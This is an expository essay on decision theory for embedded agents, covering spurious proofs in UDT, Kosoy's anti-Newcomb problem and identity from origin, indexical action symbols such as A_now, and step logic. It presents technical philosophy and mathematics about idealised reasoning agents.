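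*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent choosing between 5 and 10 can end up taking 5, even though its utility equals the number it takes. For each act, the agent tries possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove the act yields. It never misses a proof because it has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether a given statement has one. The agent also knows its search order, which starts with utility 5 for the act of taking 5 and utility 0 for the act of taking 10.

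1. PA proves $A()=5 \rightarrow U()=5$ from the code of the world program, so the agent stores 5 for taking 5.
2. Suppose that PA also proves $A()=5$.
3. Then PA proves $A() \neq 10$, because the agent takes only one act.
4. It follows that PA proves $A()=10 \rightarrow U()=0$, since in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
5. The agent tries 0 first for taking 10, so it stores 0.
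6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.
7. PA can carry out steps 2 to 6 itself, so it proves $\Box(A()=5) \rightarrow A()=5$.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A()=5$.
9. If PA proves only truths, the agent really does take 5.

The proof that taking 10 yields 0 is called *spurious*. It contains no mistake, but its conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take 10. The conclusion therefore doesn't establish what the agent would have received by taking 10, though the agent uses it as if it did.

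Steps 5 and 7 rely on what the agent knows about its search. If it tried the utility 10 first for taking 10, it would choose correctly in this example. But a bounded agent can't avoid the problem just by looking for the shortest proofs, as Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In his example, act 1 pays 5 and any other act pays 10. The agent takes act 1 if another program gives it a valid proof that this act is best. That program searches for a proof of $X$, the statement that act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes act 1, which makes $X$ true. PA therefore proves $\Box X \rightarrow X$, so by Löb's theorem it proves $X$, and the agent gets 5. Slepnev then supposes that the world runs a long calculation before it pays out 10. An ordinary proof that the other act pays 10 has to include that calculation,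 but the spurious proof doesn't. An agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

Nesov's repair is to add a step at the beginning of the decision rule:

1. If the formal system proves $A() \neq a$ for some act $a$, take $a$ immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act $a$, find a $u$ for which the system proves $A()=a \rightarrow U()=u$.
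3. Take the act with the highest $u$.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take 10, the agent would take 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, there is no such proof. PA also can't prove that taking 10 yields 0, because the code of the world program gives a proof that taking 10 yields 10, and the two together would imply that the agent doesn't take 10. The agent therefore finds the values 5 and 10 and takes 10.

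Slepnev uses the same argument for Newcomb's problem. PA proves that taking one box yields \$1,000,000 and that taking two boxes yields \$1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields \$42, PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take one box, and the first step would then make the agent take one box. The agent therefore compares only the two correct values and takes one box.

Benson-Tilsen shows that a suitable search order has the same effect as the extra step. For every act, the agent first tries an imaginary utility higher than any real one, or the highest possible utility if there is one. A proof that it won't take some act would then make that act look as good as possible. He also proves that, for agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best act in every world. For example, the order that tries 5 first for taking 5 and 10 first for taking 10 gives the right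 answer with the original payoffs, but it fails if taking 5 is worth 20. If PA proved that the agent takes 10, the agent would store the spurious value 5 for taking 5 and the true value 10 for taking 10, and would take 10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent takes 10, so the agent gets 10 instead of 20.

Benson-Tilsen objects to the repair because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the extra step if it could rewrite itself. The agent also relies on a halting oracle, which no bounded agent has. An earlier version of Slepnev's agent had no oracle and searched for proofs up to a maximum length, but he was dissatisfied because nothing in the world program determines what that length should be.

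The repair also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. If an agent is certain that it won't take an act, the act has probability 0, and the usual formula for expected utility given that act divides by zero. The obvious equivalent of Nesov's step is to take any act with probability 0 immediately, but Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for probabilities of logical statements, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitely small number.

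Another suggestion in the discussion of Slepnev's post was to give each copy of the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that the agent could never be certain that it won't take an act. Slepnev replied that this works in Newcomb's problem only if the player and the predictor's copy act at random together. Suppose that they do so independently and that the agent has already worked out that its program normally takes both boxes. If it imagines taking one box, the likely explanation is a random slip by the player alone. The predictor's copy would still have taken both, so that box would be empty. Linking the two sources of randomness solves this, but someone then has to identify the copies in advance, and the agent was supposed to find them itself.

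Preventing the agent from proving what it will do doesn't rule out every misleading proof. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Since PA is almost certainly consistent, act 1 seems to be worth 10. But if the agent takes act 1, then PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, PA is consistent. PA also proves that the agent takes act 1, because the agent's reasoning can be checked in PA. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. This argument can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Nesov's step doesn't help, because PA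 can't prove that the agent will avoid act 1. Few real decisions depend on whether PA is consistent, however.

Sometimes we also want to consider an alternative after learning what an agent will do. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, so a brain scan can show that it will choose 5. It still makes sense to ask what the agent would have received for choosing 10. MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions *counterpossibles*, because a program can't return anything other than what it returns. They argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of counterpossibles.

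### Recognising copies

An agent's knowledge of its code causes much trouble, and Benson-Tilsen mentions a rule that ignores this knowledge. The agent could ask what the world would return if another program $\pi$, which takes act $a$, stood in the agent's place. This would evaluate every act correctly in his simple worlds. He still uses statements about $A()$ because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise their own copies.

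The *prisoner's dilemma* shows how an agent can benefit from finding itself by its source code. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player a higher utility whatever the other player does. If both players run the same program, however, the agent can prove that they will make the same choice. Then $A()=\text{cooperate}$ implies a utility of 3 and $A()=\text{defect}$ implies a utility of 1, so the agent cooperates. Replacing only one of the players with a different program would remove this connection between their choices.

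Slepnev notes that his proof for Newcomb's problem extends easily to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In the discussion of his post, one participant rated games between different programs as moderately difficult, and said that for games with different payoffs "we have no foothold at all". If the agent can't prove a utility for some act, the rule fails.

An agent can recognise a predictor's copy of itself even if the copy is incomplete. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"* argues that the agent's decision algorithm is what matters in Newcomb's problem, and this algorithm is a much smaller part of a person than everything she has seen and learned. Omega, the predictor, may have run only the algorithm.

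### The anti-Newcomb problem

Recognising a copy can also be harmful. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Identity and quining in UDT*, starts with a version of UDT that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Let $I$ be the set of possible inputs and $O$ the set of possible outputs. On input $i$, the agent returns

$$A(i) = \Big(\arg\max_{f:\,I \to O} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U() \mid A(j)=f(j)\ \text{for all } j \in I\,\big]\Big)(i).$$

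For each policy $f$, the agent supposes that its own program $A$ computes $f$, then estimates the utility of the world under that supposition, using its logical uncertainty about what programs return. It applies the policy with the highest estimate to the input it has received. Quining allows $A$ to appear in its own definition. Under this rule, the agent counts as itself everything in the world that it takes to depend on what $A$ computes, because the supposition covers all of it.

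In Kosoy's *anti-Newcomb problem*, Omega fills the boxes in the usual way, except that it doesn't simulate the player. It simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. The payoffs are:

| Simulated agent | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | \$1,000,000 | \$1,001,000 |
| Takes both | \$0 | \$1,000 |

To a UDT agent, this looks just like Newcomb's problem. It supposes that its program takes one box, concludes that the simulated agent does the same, and leaves with \$1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes and leaves with \$1,001,000, because the simulated agent is still a UDT agent and takes one box. Kosoy adds that a UDT agent facing this problem would choose to rewrite itself if it could, so UDT doesn't always endorse its own decision rule. She thinks that UDT uses too little information to decide what counts as itself, but she doesn't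 conclude that causal decision theory is better. The builder of a robot knows where its program is running, so the robot may have no reason to treat a simulation as itself just because it has the same source code.

The most common reply to Kosoy was that, for any decision theory, someone can construct a problem on which it does badly. A commenter called KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a particular algorithm. The algorithm does badly there, but that is no reason to think it irrational. Kosoy answered that the proton beam depends on which algorithm the agent runs, whereas a fair problem should depend only on the agent's decisions. Her anti-Newcomb problem meets this standard, because anyone who takes both boxes gets \$1,001,000, whatever their reasons.

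Some versions of the complaint are fair, though. Let XDT be the correct decision theory, whatever it is, and suppose that Omega penalises the player for doing what an XDT agent would do. A deterministic XDT agent always loses. Kosoy answered that XDT could choose at random, with equal probabilities, so that nobody could do better by acting differently. A commenter objected that Omega could then penalise a particular set of probabilities. Kosoy replied that if Omega announces the probabilities, the agent can choose others. If Omega instead compares the player's probabilities with XDT's, Kosoy would give the agent random bits that its copies share and Omega can't see. The commenter thought that this "defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor". Kosoy wants an agent that does as well as possible on a wide class of problems, and the class that remains still includes Newcomb's problem.

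Kosoy and another commenter, Manfred, disagree more sharply about what XDT should do if Omega simulates an XDT agent to fill the boxes. Kosoy expects it to take both boxes and get \$1,000. Manfred thought it should take one box, since the simulated agent would then do the same and XDT would get \$1,000,000. Kosoy judges the choice from the position of whoever builds the agent. If XDT takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty whatever agent the builder creates, and no agent can get more than \$1,000. By Kosoy's standard, XDT succeeds if it does at least as well as any other agent would in its place, even if all of them do badly. Manfred instead treats XDT's decision as controlling what is in the box. Their dispute resembles the original one about Newcomb's problem, but it concerns which agent to build as well as which act to choose.

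### Identity from origin

Kosoy proposes that an agent should identify itself by its origin. She calls whatever created the agent its *precursor*, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the same agent. In her formal model, the precursor is a program $\mathrm{Pre}$ that takes no input and outputs the agent's program. The agent then makes suppositions about what its precursor produced. Her simplest rule is

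$$A(i) = \Big(\arg\max_{f:\,I \to O} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U() \mid \mathrm{Pre}()(j)=f(j)\ \text{for all } j \in I\,\big]\Big)(i).$$

The agent's program no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the agent doesn't need its own source code. In the original anti-Newcomb problem, the precursor's choice of program doesn't affect the UDT agent that Omega simulates. The agent therefore expects \$1,000 more from taking both boxes, and it gets \$1,001,000.

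The rule can fail if Omega simulates an agent that uses this rule. A player with enough computing power may suspect that its precursor built an agent that reasons this way. Supposing that the agent takes one box is then evidence that agents of this kind do, including Omega's, and the player may take one box after all. Kosoy tries several other suppositions to prevent this.

| What the agent supposes its precursor produced | Condition in the expected value | Needs its own source code? |
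|---|---|---|
| A program that computes policy $f$ | $\mathrm{Pre}()(j)=f(j)$ for all $j$ | No |
| A table listing the output of $f$ for every input | $\mathrm{Pre}()=\mathrm{LUT}(f)$ | No |
| A program that waits for time $T_1$ and then runs $\pi$ | $\mathrm{Pre}()=S_{T_1}(\pi)$ | No |
| Some program whose first line returns $o$ on input $i$ | $\mathrm{Pre}() \in F_{i,o}$ | No |
| The agent's own program, with that line added at the start | $\mathrm{Pre}()=\hat{F}_{i,o}(A)$ | Yes |

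A lookup table doesn't reason, so its outputs aren't evidence about how Omega's simulated agent reasons. But a table for 100-bit inputs would have more than $10^{30}$ entries, far too many for a bounded agent to store. Kosoy therefore replaces the table with an arbitrary program $\pi$. This could produce an endless loop, because the best $\pi$ might be the decision rule itself. To avoid this, she gives the agent a time limit. The agent spends time $T_1$ searching for the best program and the rest running it on its input. The supposition includes the same delay, so that the agent accounts for the time it spends choosing. She points out that this is inefficient, because the agent ignores its actual input while it searches.

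Considering only the output for the actual input takes less computation, but when the two copies in the earlier example must give different answers, the copy that sees 1 has no definite idea of what its program does on 2. Adding the line to the agent's own program solves this by letting the agent work out how it would respond to other inputs, but it brings back quining. In a footnote, Kosoy acknowledges that this leaves out agents that can't access their source code, which have to use the lookup table, the delayed program or the single line.

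These three rules require a description of the precursor instead. If the precursor is a human programmer, she would have to write a formal model of herself into the AI, which Kosoy considers unrealistic. Kosoy planned to replace the programmer with a generic precursor, based on a description of the AI's hardware and a probability distribution over theories of physics. Avoiding quining may therefore have little benefit for a bounded agent, since a program's own text could be much shorter than a description of what created it.

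One commenter worried that an agent that identifies itself by its origin would no longer cooperate with its copies. Kosoy replied that it still would if their precursors were related in the right way. For example, if Omega copied the agent after its creation, what the precursor produced determines what both copies do. If two unrelated designers happen to write the same program, one designer's choice doesn't affect the other's program, and Kosoy doesn't think the agents should cooperate. Dai suggested a case where this matters, in which a human-built AI meets an alien AI in space and each must decide whether to build up arms, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that, under Kosoy's rules, the decision depends on how strongly the AI thinks its human designer's choice correlates with the alien designer's. A comment under Dai's original post had proposed something similar, an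 AI that returns what its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have put in a giant lookup table.

Dai also raised a more basic difficulty. A successor with more computing power than its precursor may be able to run the precursor's program and see what it produced. It would then know that almost all of its suppositions about the precursor's output are false, just as the agent in the five-and-ten problem knows that it won't take 10. Kosoy suggested that the successor should estimate expected values using only as much computing power as the precursor had, because a precursor can't simulate itself. The successor could use its additional power to consider more policies. The limit on estimation would stop the successor from learning its precursor's output before it decides, but only by keeping it from doing a calculation that it could do.

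## Basic symbols for past, present and future actions

Each decision rule in the last section needs the text of a program, either the agent's own or that of whatever created it. An agent with the basic symbols $A_{past}$, $A_{now}$ and $A_{next}$ can refer to its previous, present and next actions without that text. It uses the symbols like names, in sentences such as $A_{now}=1$ or $A_{next}=A_{now}$. This simple three-symbol language is meant for comparison and is not a published system, but its parts have close precedents in research on robots and automated reasoning.

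### What the symbols refer to

In the notation of the formal model, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, the symbols refer at step $t$ to

$$A_{past}: a_{t-1}, \qquad A_{now}: a_t, \qquad A_{next}: a_{t+1}.$$

The agent doesn't need to store this rule or know the value of $t$, because the symbols get their reference from how the agent uses them. $A_{now}$ refers to whatever the present deliberation outputs, since the agent's machinery carries out action 1 when the agent concludes that $A_{now}=1$. Brody, Cox and Perlis (2014), in *Incorporating Elements of a Processual Self into Active Logic*, propose a similar mechanism, in which a reasoning program starts the module that performs A when it infers the sentence Action(A). Their term PreviousThought, which refers to the conclusion the program has just drawn, resembles $A_{past}$. An agent gives $A_{past}$ its reference by storing each action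 after taking it and reading the stored value at the next step. $A_{next}$ refers to the output of a deliberation that hasn't started yet.

The agent knows about these actions in different ways. It knows its past action from a record, which may be wrong, and it can no longer change that action. Perlis argues in *Consciousness as Self-Function* that an agent needs a concept of itself to notice and correct its errors as its own. An agent with a symbol for its past action can at least state such an error, for example that the record gives $A_{past}=0$ but the world looks as it would if $A_{past}=1$.

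The present action is open until the agent chooses. While deliberating, the agent can suppose that $A_{now}=0$ and then that $A_{now}=1$. It makes one of these true by reaching a conclusion, so it doesn't have to find out which is true. Whether it can also assign probabilities to them is disputed. $A_{now}$ refers to the output of the deliberation, so the agent needs a bridging axiom to connect it to the arm's movement, which may differ if the arm jams.

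The agent has to predict its next action. It can influence that action today, for instance by leaving a different record for tomorrow, but tomorrow's deliberation will determine what it does. Someone may intend to go running in the morning and still expect to stay in bed.

Some agents need none of these symbols. An agent that looks up a fixed response to each signal has no use for $A_{now}$. It needs the symbol when it starts to compare what would follow from different choices. *Self-Consciousness in Cognitive Systems* (Beckermann 2003) makes a similar point about symbols for the self. A system can store the fact that an apple is half a metre in front without naming itself, because it records every position relative to itself. On Beckermann's account, it needs an internal name for itself only after it starts to represent what other systems believe and want.

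### When today becomes yesterday

At the end of each step, the agent has to update the sentences it has stored about its actions:

$$A_{next} \to A_{now}, \qquad A_{now} \to A_{past}.$$

When a day passes, the agent must change "next" to "now" and "now" to "past" at the same time. Suppose it has stored the prediction $A_{next}=A_{now}$, meaning that tomorrow it will repeat today's action. The next day this should become $A_{now}=A_{past}$. If the agent first changed "next" to "now" and then changed every "now" to "past", it would get $A_{past}=A_{past}$, which is true whatever the agent does.

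The old $A_{past}$ is now two steps back, and the language has no symbol for it. The agent can forget it or store it with a date, such as "the action on day 1 was 0". In the three-day example, the agent can forget the older action because the penalty depends only on the previous day's action.

Suppose the agent doesn't update its sentences. On day 1 the signal is 0, so it picks 0 and stores $A_{now}=0$. On day 2 the signal is 1. If it deliberates as usual, it concludes that $A_{now}=1$, which contradicts the stored sentence, and ordinary logic lets it derive anything from a contradiction. If it trusts the stored sentence instead, it treats today's choice as already made and picks 0 again. Its expected score over the last two days is then 1.3 points, when it could have been 4.7.

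Jenann Ismael's *Me, again* explains why this mistake is easy to make with words like "today". Two thoughts containing "today" look alike to the person thinking them, even if they are about different days, so the person has to keep track of which day each is about before combining them. The action symbols carry the same risk, but "I" does not, because all of a person's "I" thoughts are about the same person.

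If the agent predicted yesterday that $A_{next}=1$, the rule turns this into $A_{now}=1$. In a system like Brody and colleagues', where inferring an action starts it, the agent would then do what it predicted without deliberating. It should therefore store the prediction as something like "yesterday I expected that $A_{now}=1$", which it can use as evidence or as a plan.

The agent also has to keep $A_{now}$ unchanged in some sentences as time passes. In *Now*, Haythem Ismail distinguishes two uses of the word "now". In "It is now raining", it marks the present, and the sentence may be false an hour later. In a note on a door that reads "I am not in now", it refers to whatever time someone reads the note. A standing rule such as "if the signal is 1, choose $A_{now}=1$" works like the note. If the agent replaced $A_{now}$ with $A_{past}$ in this rule, the rule would become a claim about a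 past action and could no longer guide the agent's current choice.

Updating can't help with a sentence that has no time-bound symbol. On day 1, the agent may conclude from the signal that "the best act is 0" and store only this conclusion. On day 2, nothing in the sentence shows that it has expired. Ismael discusses philosopher John Perry's example of Z-land, where people never travel or talk to outsiders. Their weather reports don't mention a place, and they don't need to until somebody leaves. An agent's conclusions can leave out the time in the same way, but every agent moves to a new time at each step.

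### The three-day problem in this language

To write down the whole example, we also need $S_{now}$ and $S_{next}$ for today's and tomorrow's signals. The agent earns 4 points for matching the signal and loses 3 for changing its action. Let $V(b)$ be the number of points it expects on day 3 if it picks $b$ on day 2. On day 1, the value of choosing $a$ is

$$4\,[a=S_{now}] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\,4\,[A_{next}=S_{next}] - 3\,[A_{next}\neq a] + V(A_{next})\,\big].$$

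A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the expected value supposing that $A_{now}=a$. The function $V$ is necessary because the three symbols don't cover day 3. With a longer horizon, the agent could still use three symbols and a table of values for $V$.

| Later selves | Assumption about $A_{next}$ | $V(0)$ | $V(1)$ | Value of $A_{now}=0$ | Value of $A_{now}=1$ |
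|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | $A_{next}=A_{now}$ | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Follow the signal | $A_{next}=S_{next}$ | 1.3 | 3.7 | 8.76 | 7.16 |
| Choose optimally | $A_{next}=S_{next}$ if $A_{now}=0$, and $A_{next}=1$ if $A_{now}=1$ | 1.3 | 3.7 | 8.76 | 7.3 |

In the last row, for example, if $A_{now}=0$, the agent earns 4 points today. If tomorrow's signal is 1, it will switch, for 4 − 3 + 3.7 = 4.7. If the signal is 0, it will stay, for 4 + 1.3 = 5.3. The total is 4 + 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 5.3 = 8.76, the same total that the source-code agent found by running its own program.

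Overnight, $A_{now}=0$ becomes $A_{past}=0$. If the signal on day 2 is 1, switching is worth 4.7 and staying is worth 1.3, so the agent concludes that $A_{now}=1$. On day 3 it has the record $A_{past}=1$ and no longer needs to know what it did on day 1.

A wrong record of a past action can change the agent's next choice. Suppose the agent picked 1 on day 1 but its memory contains $A_{past}=0$, and the signal on day 2 is 0. The agent picks 0 and expects 4 + 1.3 = 5.3. Because it has actually switched, the penalty reduces this to 2.3, whereas staying with 1 would have been worth 3.7.

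On day 1 this agent considers only four combinations of an act and a signal, but it needs some source for the assumption about $A_{next}$ and for the two values of $V$. The source-code agent can work them out from its program, even after someone changes the program. An agent with only the symbols would keep assuming that its later selves follow the signal until it learned otherwise from its records or from someone else.

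### Why a description may not be enough

In 1979 John Perry told a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag. He stopped to fix his own bag when he realised that he was making the mess. Perry asked what he had come to believe that made him stop. As Molyneux and Teller explain in *Modeling De Se Belief*, learning that John Perry was making the mess wouldn't have been enough if he didn't know that he was John Perry. Nor would learning it about a man in a loud shirt whom he saw in a mirror, unless he realised that he was that man. Perry could believe any such description without recognising himself in it. He concluded that explaining his behaviour requires the word "I", an *indexical*, which is a word whose reference depends on who uses it and when.

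The same problem arises with time. Ismail points out that someone who believes a fire alarm is sounding at 12:00 won't leave the building unless she also believes that it is now 12:00. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, holds that the cases with "I" and "now" are the same phenomenon, so one account should cover both.

Perry was writing about people, but his argument also seems to apply to source code. Suppose an agent proves that the program with text $z$ returns 1. Anyone else could prove this too, but they wouldn't act on it. In the proof-searching agents, the last line of the program turns the result into a choice. These agents don't need a word like "I" for that step, but they rely on the role the calculation plays in their own machinery, which a description of the program can't replace.

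Also in 1979, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world except which of the two they are. If beliefs only ruled out ways the world might be, the gods would have nothing left to learn. Lewis therefore proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as being the shopper with the torn bag. On this account, an agent that concludes that $A_{now}=1$ locates itself within the world, among the pairs of an agent and a time in which that agent chooses 1.

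Lewis had to explain how people can have beliefs about themselves without realising it. In his example, someone sees a reflection of a person whose trousers are on fire and doesn't realise that she is looking at herself. She ascribes to herself the property of watching someone with burning trousers, but not the property of wearing them. Molyneux and Teller accept that this distinguishes the two beliefs, but they object that Lewis never explains what it is to ascribe a property to oneself. The agent must have some way of representing itself, and Lewis doesn't say what connects that representation to putting out the fire.

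Their own explanation is that a belief counts as being about oneself because it triggers the right kind of action, and that it needs no special subjective quality beforehand. A proper name could then serve the same function as "I". When Tarzan says "Tarzan hungry!", he knows that he is the one who is hungry. Perry later came to a similar view, writing that what we need is "the function that the first person performs".

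Ismail reaches the same conclusion about robots. In conversation, "I" refers to different people because different people use it. A robot's internal language has only one user, so its symbol for itself always refers to that robot and can be an ordinary constant with a special connection to action. Ismael and Pollock argue in *So You Think You Exist?* that a robot capable of human-like thought would need terms for "I", "here" and "now" that don't describe what they refer to. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Ismail's constant doesn't describe the robot either. Both accounts rely on the symbol's role, and they differ over whether to call it an indexical.

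The sceptics have a good case about "I", but it doesn't extend to $A_{now}$. An agent can keep one name for itself because it remains the same agent, but it has a new action to choose each day. It could name its actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, but it would still need to know which one it is choosing now, and that changes from day to day. Ismail agrees that "now" is different. He keeps it out of the robot's language by putting a variable called NOW in a lower layer of the program, which handles perception and movement. The variable always contains the name of the current time, so something in the robot still has to change at each step.

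### Logics for agents that act

Several researchers have built formal languages with such terms. Lespérance and Levesque (1990), in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, use *self* and *now* as basic terms. In their logic, a sentence is true or false relative to a possible world, an agent and a time. *Self* refers to that agent, *now* refers to that time, and "here" is the position of *self*. A robot can therefore know that an object is one metre ahead without knowing where it or the object is on a map. They show that this is enough for the robot to act on the object. To navigate with a map, however, the robot must connect its own viewpoint to the map. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), they conclude that the knowledge an agent needs for action is generally of this relative kind.

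A plan in their notation can contain *now*. Ismail gives the example

$$\text{if}(\text{At}(now, \text{WalkLightOn}),\ \text{Cross},\ \text{noOp}),$$

which tells the agent to cross the street if the light is on and otherwise do nothing. Like the note on the door, the plan is about whatever time the agent carries it out.

Lespérance and Levesque also suggest a way to keep beliefs up to date that takes less work than rewriting every sentence. The agent replaces *now* in all its stored sentences with a new constant and adds one sentence stating that this constant equals *now*. As time passes, it has to change only that sentence. In the three-day example, the agent would store "the action on day 1 was 0" permanently and change "today is day 1" to "today is day 2".

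Ismail has two objections to this. The agent would have to restrict its ordinary reasoning about equality, because it could otherwise put *now* back into its stored sentences, which would then go out of date. He also finds it unnatural that the agent erases its belief about the time at every tick and doesn't remember having held it. The first objection seems more serious for a bounded agent, because acting on an outdated sentence would usually do it more harm than forgetting what time it used to be.

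The update from $A_{now}$ to $A_{past}$ has a counterpart in the *situation calculus*, a logical language that represents the state of the world by the sequence of actions that led to it. If $s$ is the present situation, $do(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$. *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, by Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, gives axioms for what an agent knows in the new situation. After acting, the agent knows that it has just performed the action. If other agents may have acted without its noticing, it loses whatever it knew about things they could have changed, unless its own action has just reset them. So an agent can be sure of its last action but very unsure about its surroundings. The sequence grows with every action, whereas an agent that stores only $A_{past}$ keeps just the latest one.

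Ismail's program records an action and moves time forward in a single step. If the time is $t_1$ and the agent performs $\alpha$, the program introduces two new times, $t_2$ and $t_3$, and stores the facts that $t_1$ comes before $t_2$, $t_2$ comes before $t_3$, and the agent did $\alpha$ at $t_2$. It then sets NOW to $t_3$. The agent never needs to rewrite anything it has stored, because all of it has a date. But Ismail proves that the agent's set of beliefs can only grow, so a robot with finite memory would eventually have to delete some of them.

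### Step logic

Reasoning also takes time, and some of an agent's beliefs may go out of date while it is thinking. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) gives the example of Dudley, who has to save Nell from an approaching train. Every second he spends planning leaves him one second less to act. A standard logic is of little use here because it treats a person as already believing everything that follows from their beliefs.

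Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis developed *step logic* for agents like Dudley. At each step the agent draws only the conclusions that it can reach by applying a rule once to its beliefs from the step before. In the version they describe in most detail, it has three special kinds of sentence. $Now(i)$ means that the current step is $i$, $K(i,B)$ means that the agent believed $B$ at step $i$, and $Contra(i,B,\neg B)$ means that at step $i$ it believed both $B$ and its negation. The agent moves from one step to the next as follows:

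1. It looks at a clock and adds $Now(i+1)$.
2. It adds any new observations.
3. If it believed $B$ and "if $B$ then $C$", it adds $C$. A similar rule covers general statements.
4. If $B$ appeared inside one of its beliefs but it didn't believe $B$ itself, it adds $\neg K(i,B)$.
5. If it believed both $B$ and $\neg B$, it adds $Contra(i,B,\neg B)$.
6. It keeps its other beliefs, except for $Now(i)$ and any pair that it has already marked as contradictory.

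An agent with no observations would believe only $Now(i)$ at each step $i$, so it would be just a clock. It can believe $Now(10)$ at step 10 and its negation at step 11 without contradicting itself.

The agent's knowledge of its own beliefs is always one step behind. At step $i+1$ it can tell what it didn't believe at step $i$, but it can't list everything it doesn't believe at the present step. That list would be infinite, and adding an item to it would change the set of beliefs the item describes. The simulation argument against predicting one's own present action is similar, because in both cases the agent would need to finish a process to use its result within that process.

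Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tested step logic on a problem by Robert Moore, in which a man reasons that he has no brother because he would know if he had one. Let $B$ mean that he has a brother. He believes the general rule

$$(Now(x) \wedge \neg K(x-1,B)) \rightarrow \neg B,$$

which means that if he didn't believe in a brother a moment ago, he doesn't have one. He also believes $P \rightarrow B$, where $P$ might be that his parents have two sons. If he knows nothing else at step $i$, he notes at $i+1$ that he didn't believe $B$, and concludes $\neg B$ at $i+2$.

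If he also believes $P$ at step $i$, he reaches both conclusions:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| $i$ | He believes $P$ and $P \rightarrow B$, but not yet $B$. |
| $i+1$ | He concludes $B$. He also notes that he didn't believe $B$ at step $i$. |
| $i+2$ | From that note he concludes $\neg B$, while still believing $B$. |
| $i+3$ | He notices the contradiction. |
| $i+4$ | He drops both, but concludes $B$ again from $P$. |

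He doesn't conclude $\neg B$ again, because he could do so only if he hadn't believed $B$ at step $i+2$, and he had. The changing "now" therefore resolves the contradiction in favour of the conclusion that still has support. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis implemented the system in Prolog, but acknowledge that this way of resolving contradictions doesn't generalise as far as they would like.

A small change to the rule makes it fail. Suppose the man believes instead that

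$$Now(x) \rightarrow (\neg K(x-1,B) \rightarrow \neg B).$$

In ordinary logic this is equivalent to the original rule. But this version lets the agent use $Now(i+1)$ to derive $\neg K(i,B) \rightarrow \neg B$, which it keeps at later steps because the formula doesn't contain $Now$. It also keeps $\neg K(i,B)$, because it will always be true that it didn't believe $B$ at step $i$. The agent therefore goes on concluding that it has no brother, even after learning that it does. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this a *dangling time parameter*. It is the same mistake as storing "the best act is 0" without recording which day it was about. They note that a special inference rule would prevent it, but they prefer to let the agent state the rule in its own language, so that it can also reason about how it reasons.

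*Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* applies the method to a puzzle in which each of three men has to work out the colour of a spot on his own forehead from how the others behave. If the others have not spoken by now, he can infer that they could not see enough to answer at once. A logic that treats every conclusion as immediate does not capture this inference. He also has to make an assumption about how quickly the others reason, because his own "now" only tracks how much time has passed.

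The "now" of step logic changes much more often than $A_{now}$ should. A chess player may draw hundreds of conclusions while considering one move, and $A_{now}$ has to refer to that move throughout. Brody and colleagues group steps into "moments", for example one moment for each main thought and the reasoning that goes with it. For $A_{now}$, the natural moment is a whole deliberation. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* complicates this by arguing that planning is itself an action. If so, "think for one more step" should be a possible value of $A_{now}$. Dudley needs this value because he has to decide when to stop planning.

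### What the symbol doesn't tell the agent about its copies

The main objection to basic symbols is that they don't connect an agent's action to the actions of others that make the same choice. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and call the copy's action $C$. The source-code agent can prove that the two choices match, but an agent that has only the symbol $A_{now}$ can't infer anything about $C$ from supposing that it cooperates. Defecting then looks better whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

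The agent needs a further premise, which it keeps while considering every possible act $a$:

$$\text{if } A_{now}=a, \text{ then } C=a.$$

With this premise, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. In the formal model, the agent's action is $\pi(m,o)$ and the copy's is $\pi'(m',o')$. The premise is justified if these actions are certain to match. They are if the policies, memories and observations are all the same, or if the differences don't affect the choice. If the policy involves chance, the two players also have to use the same random numbers.

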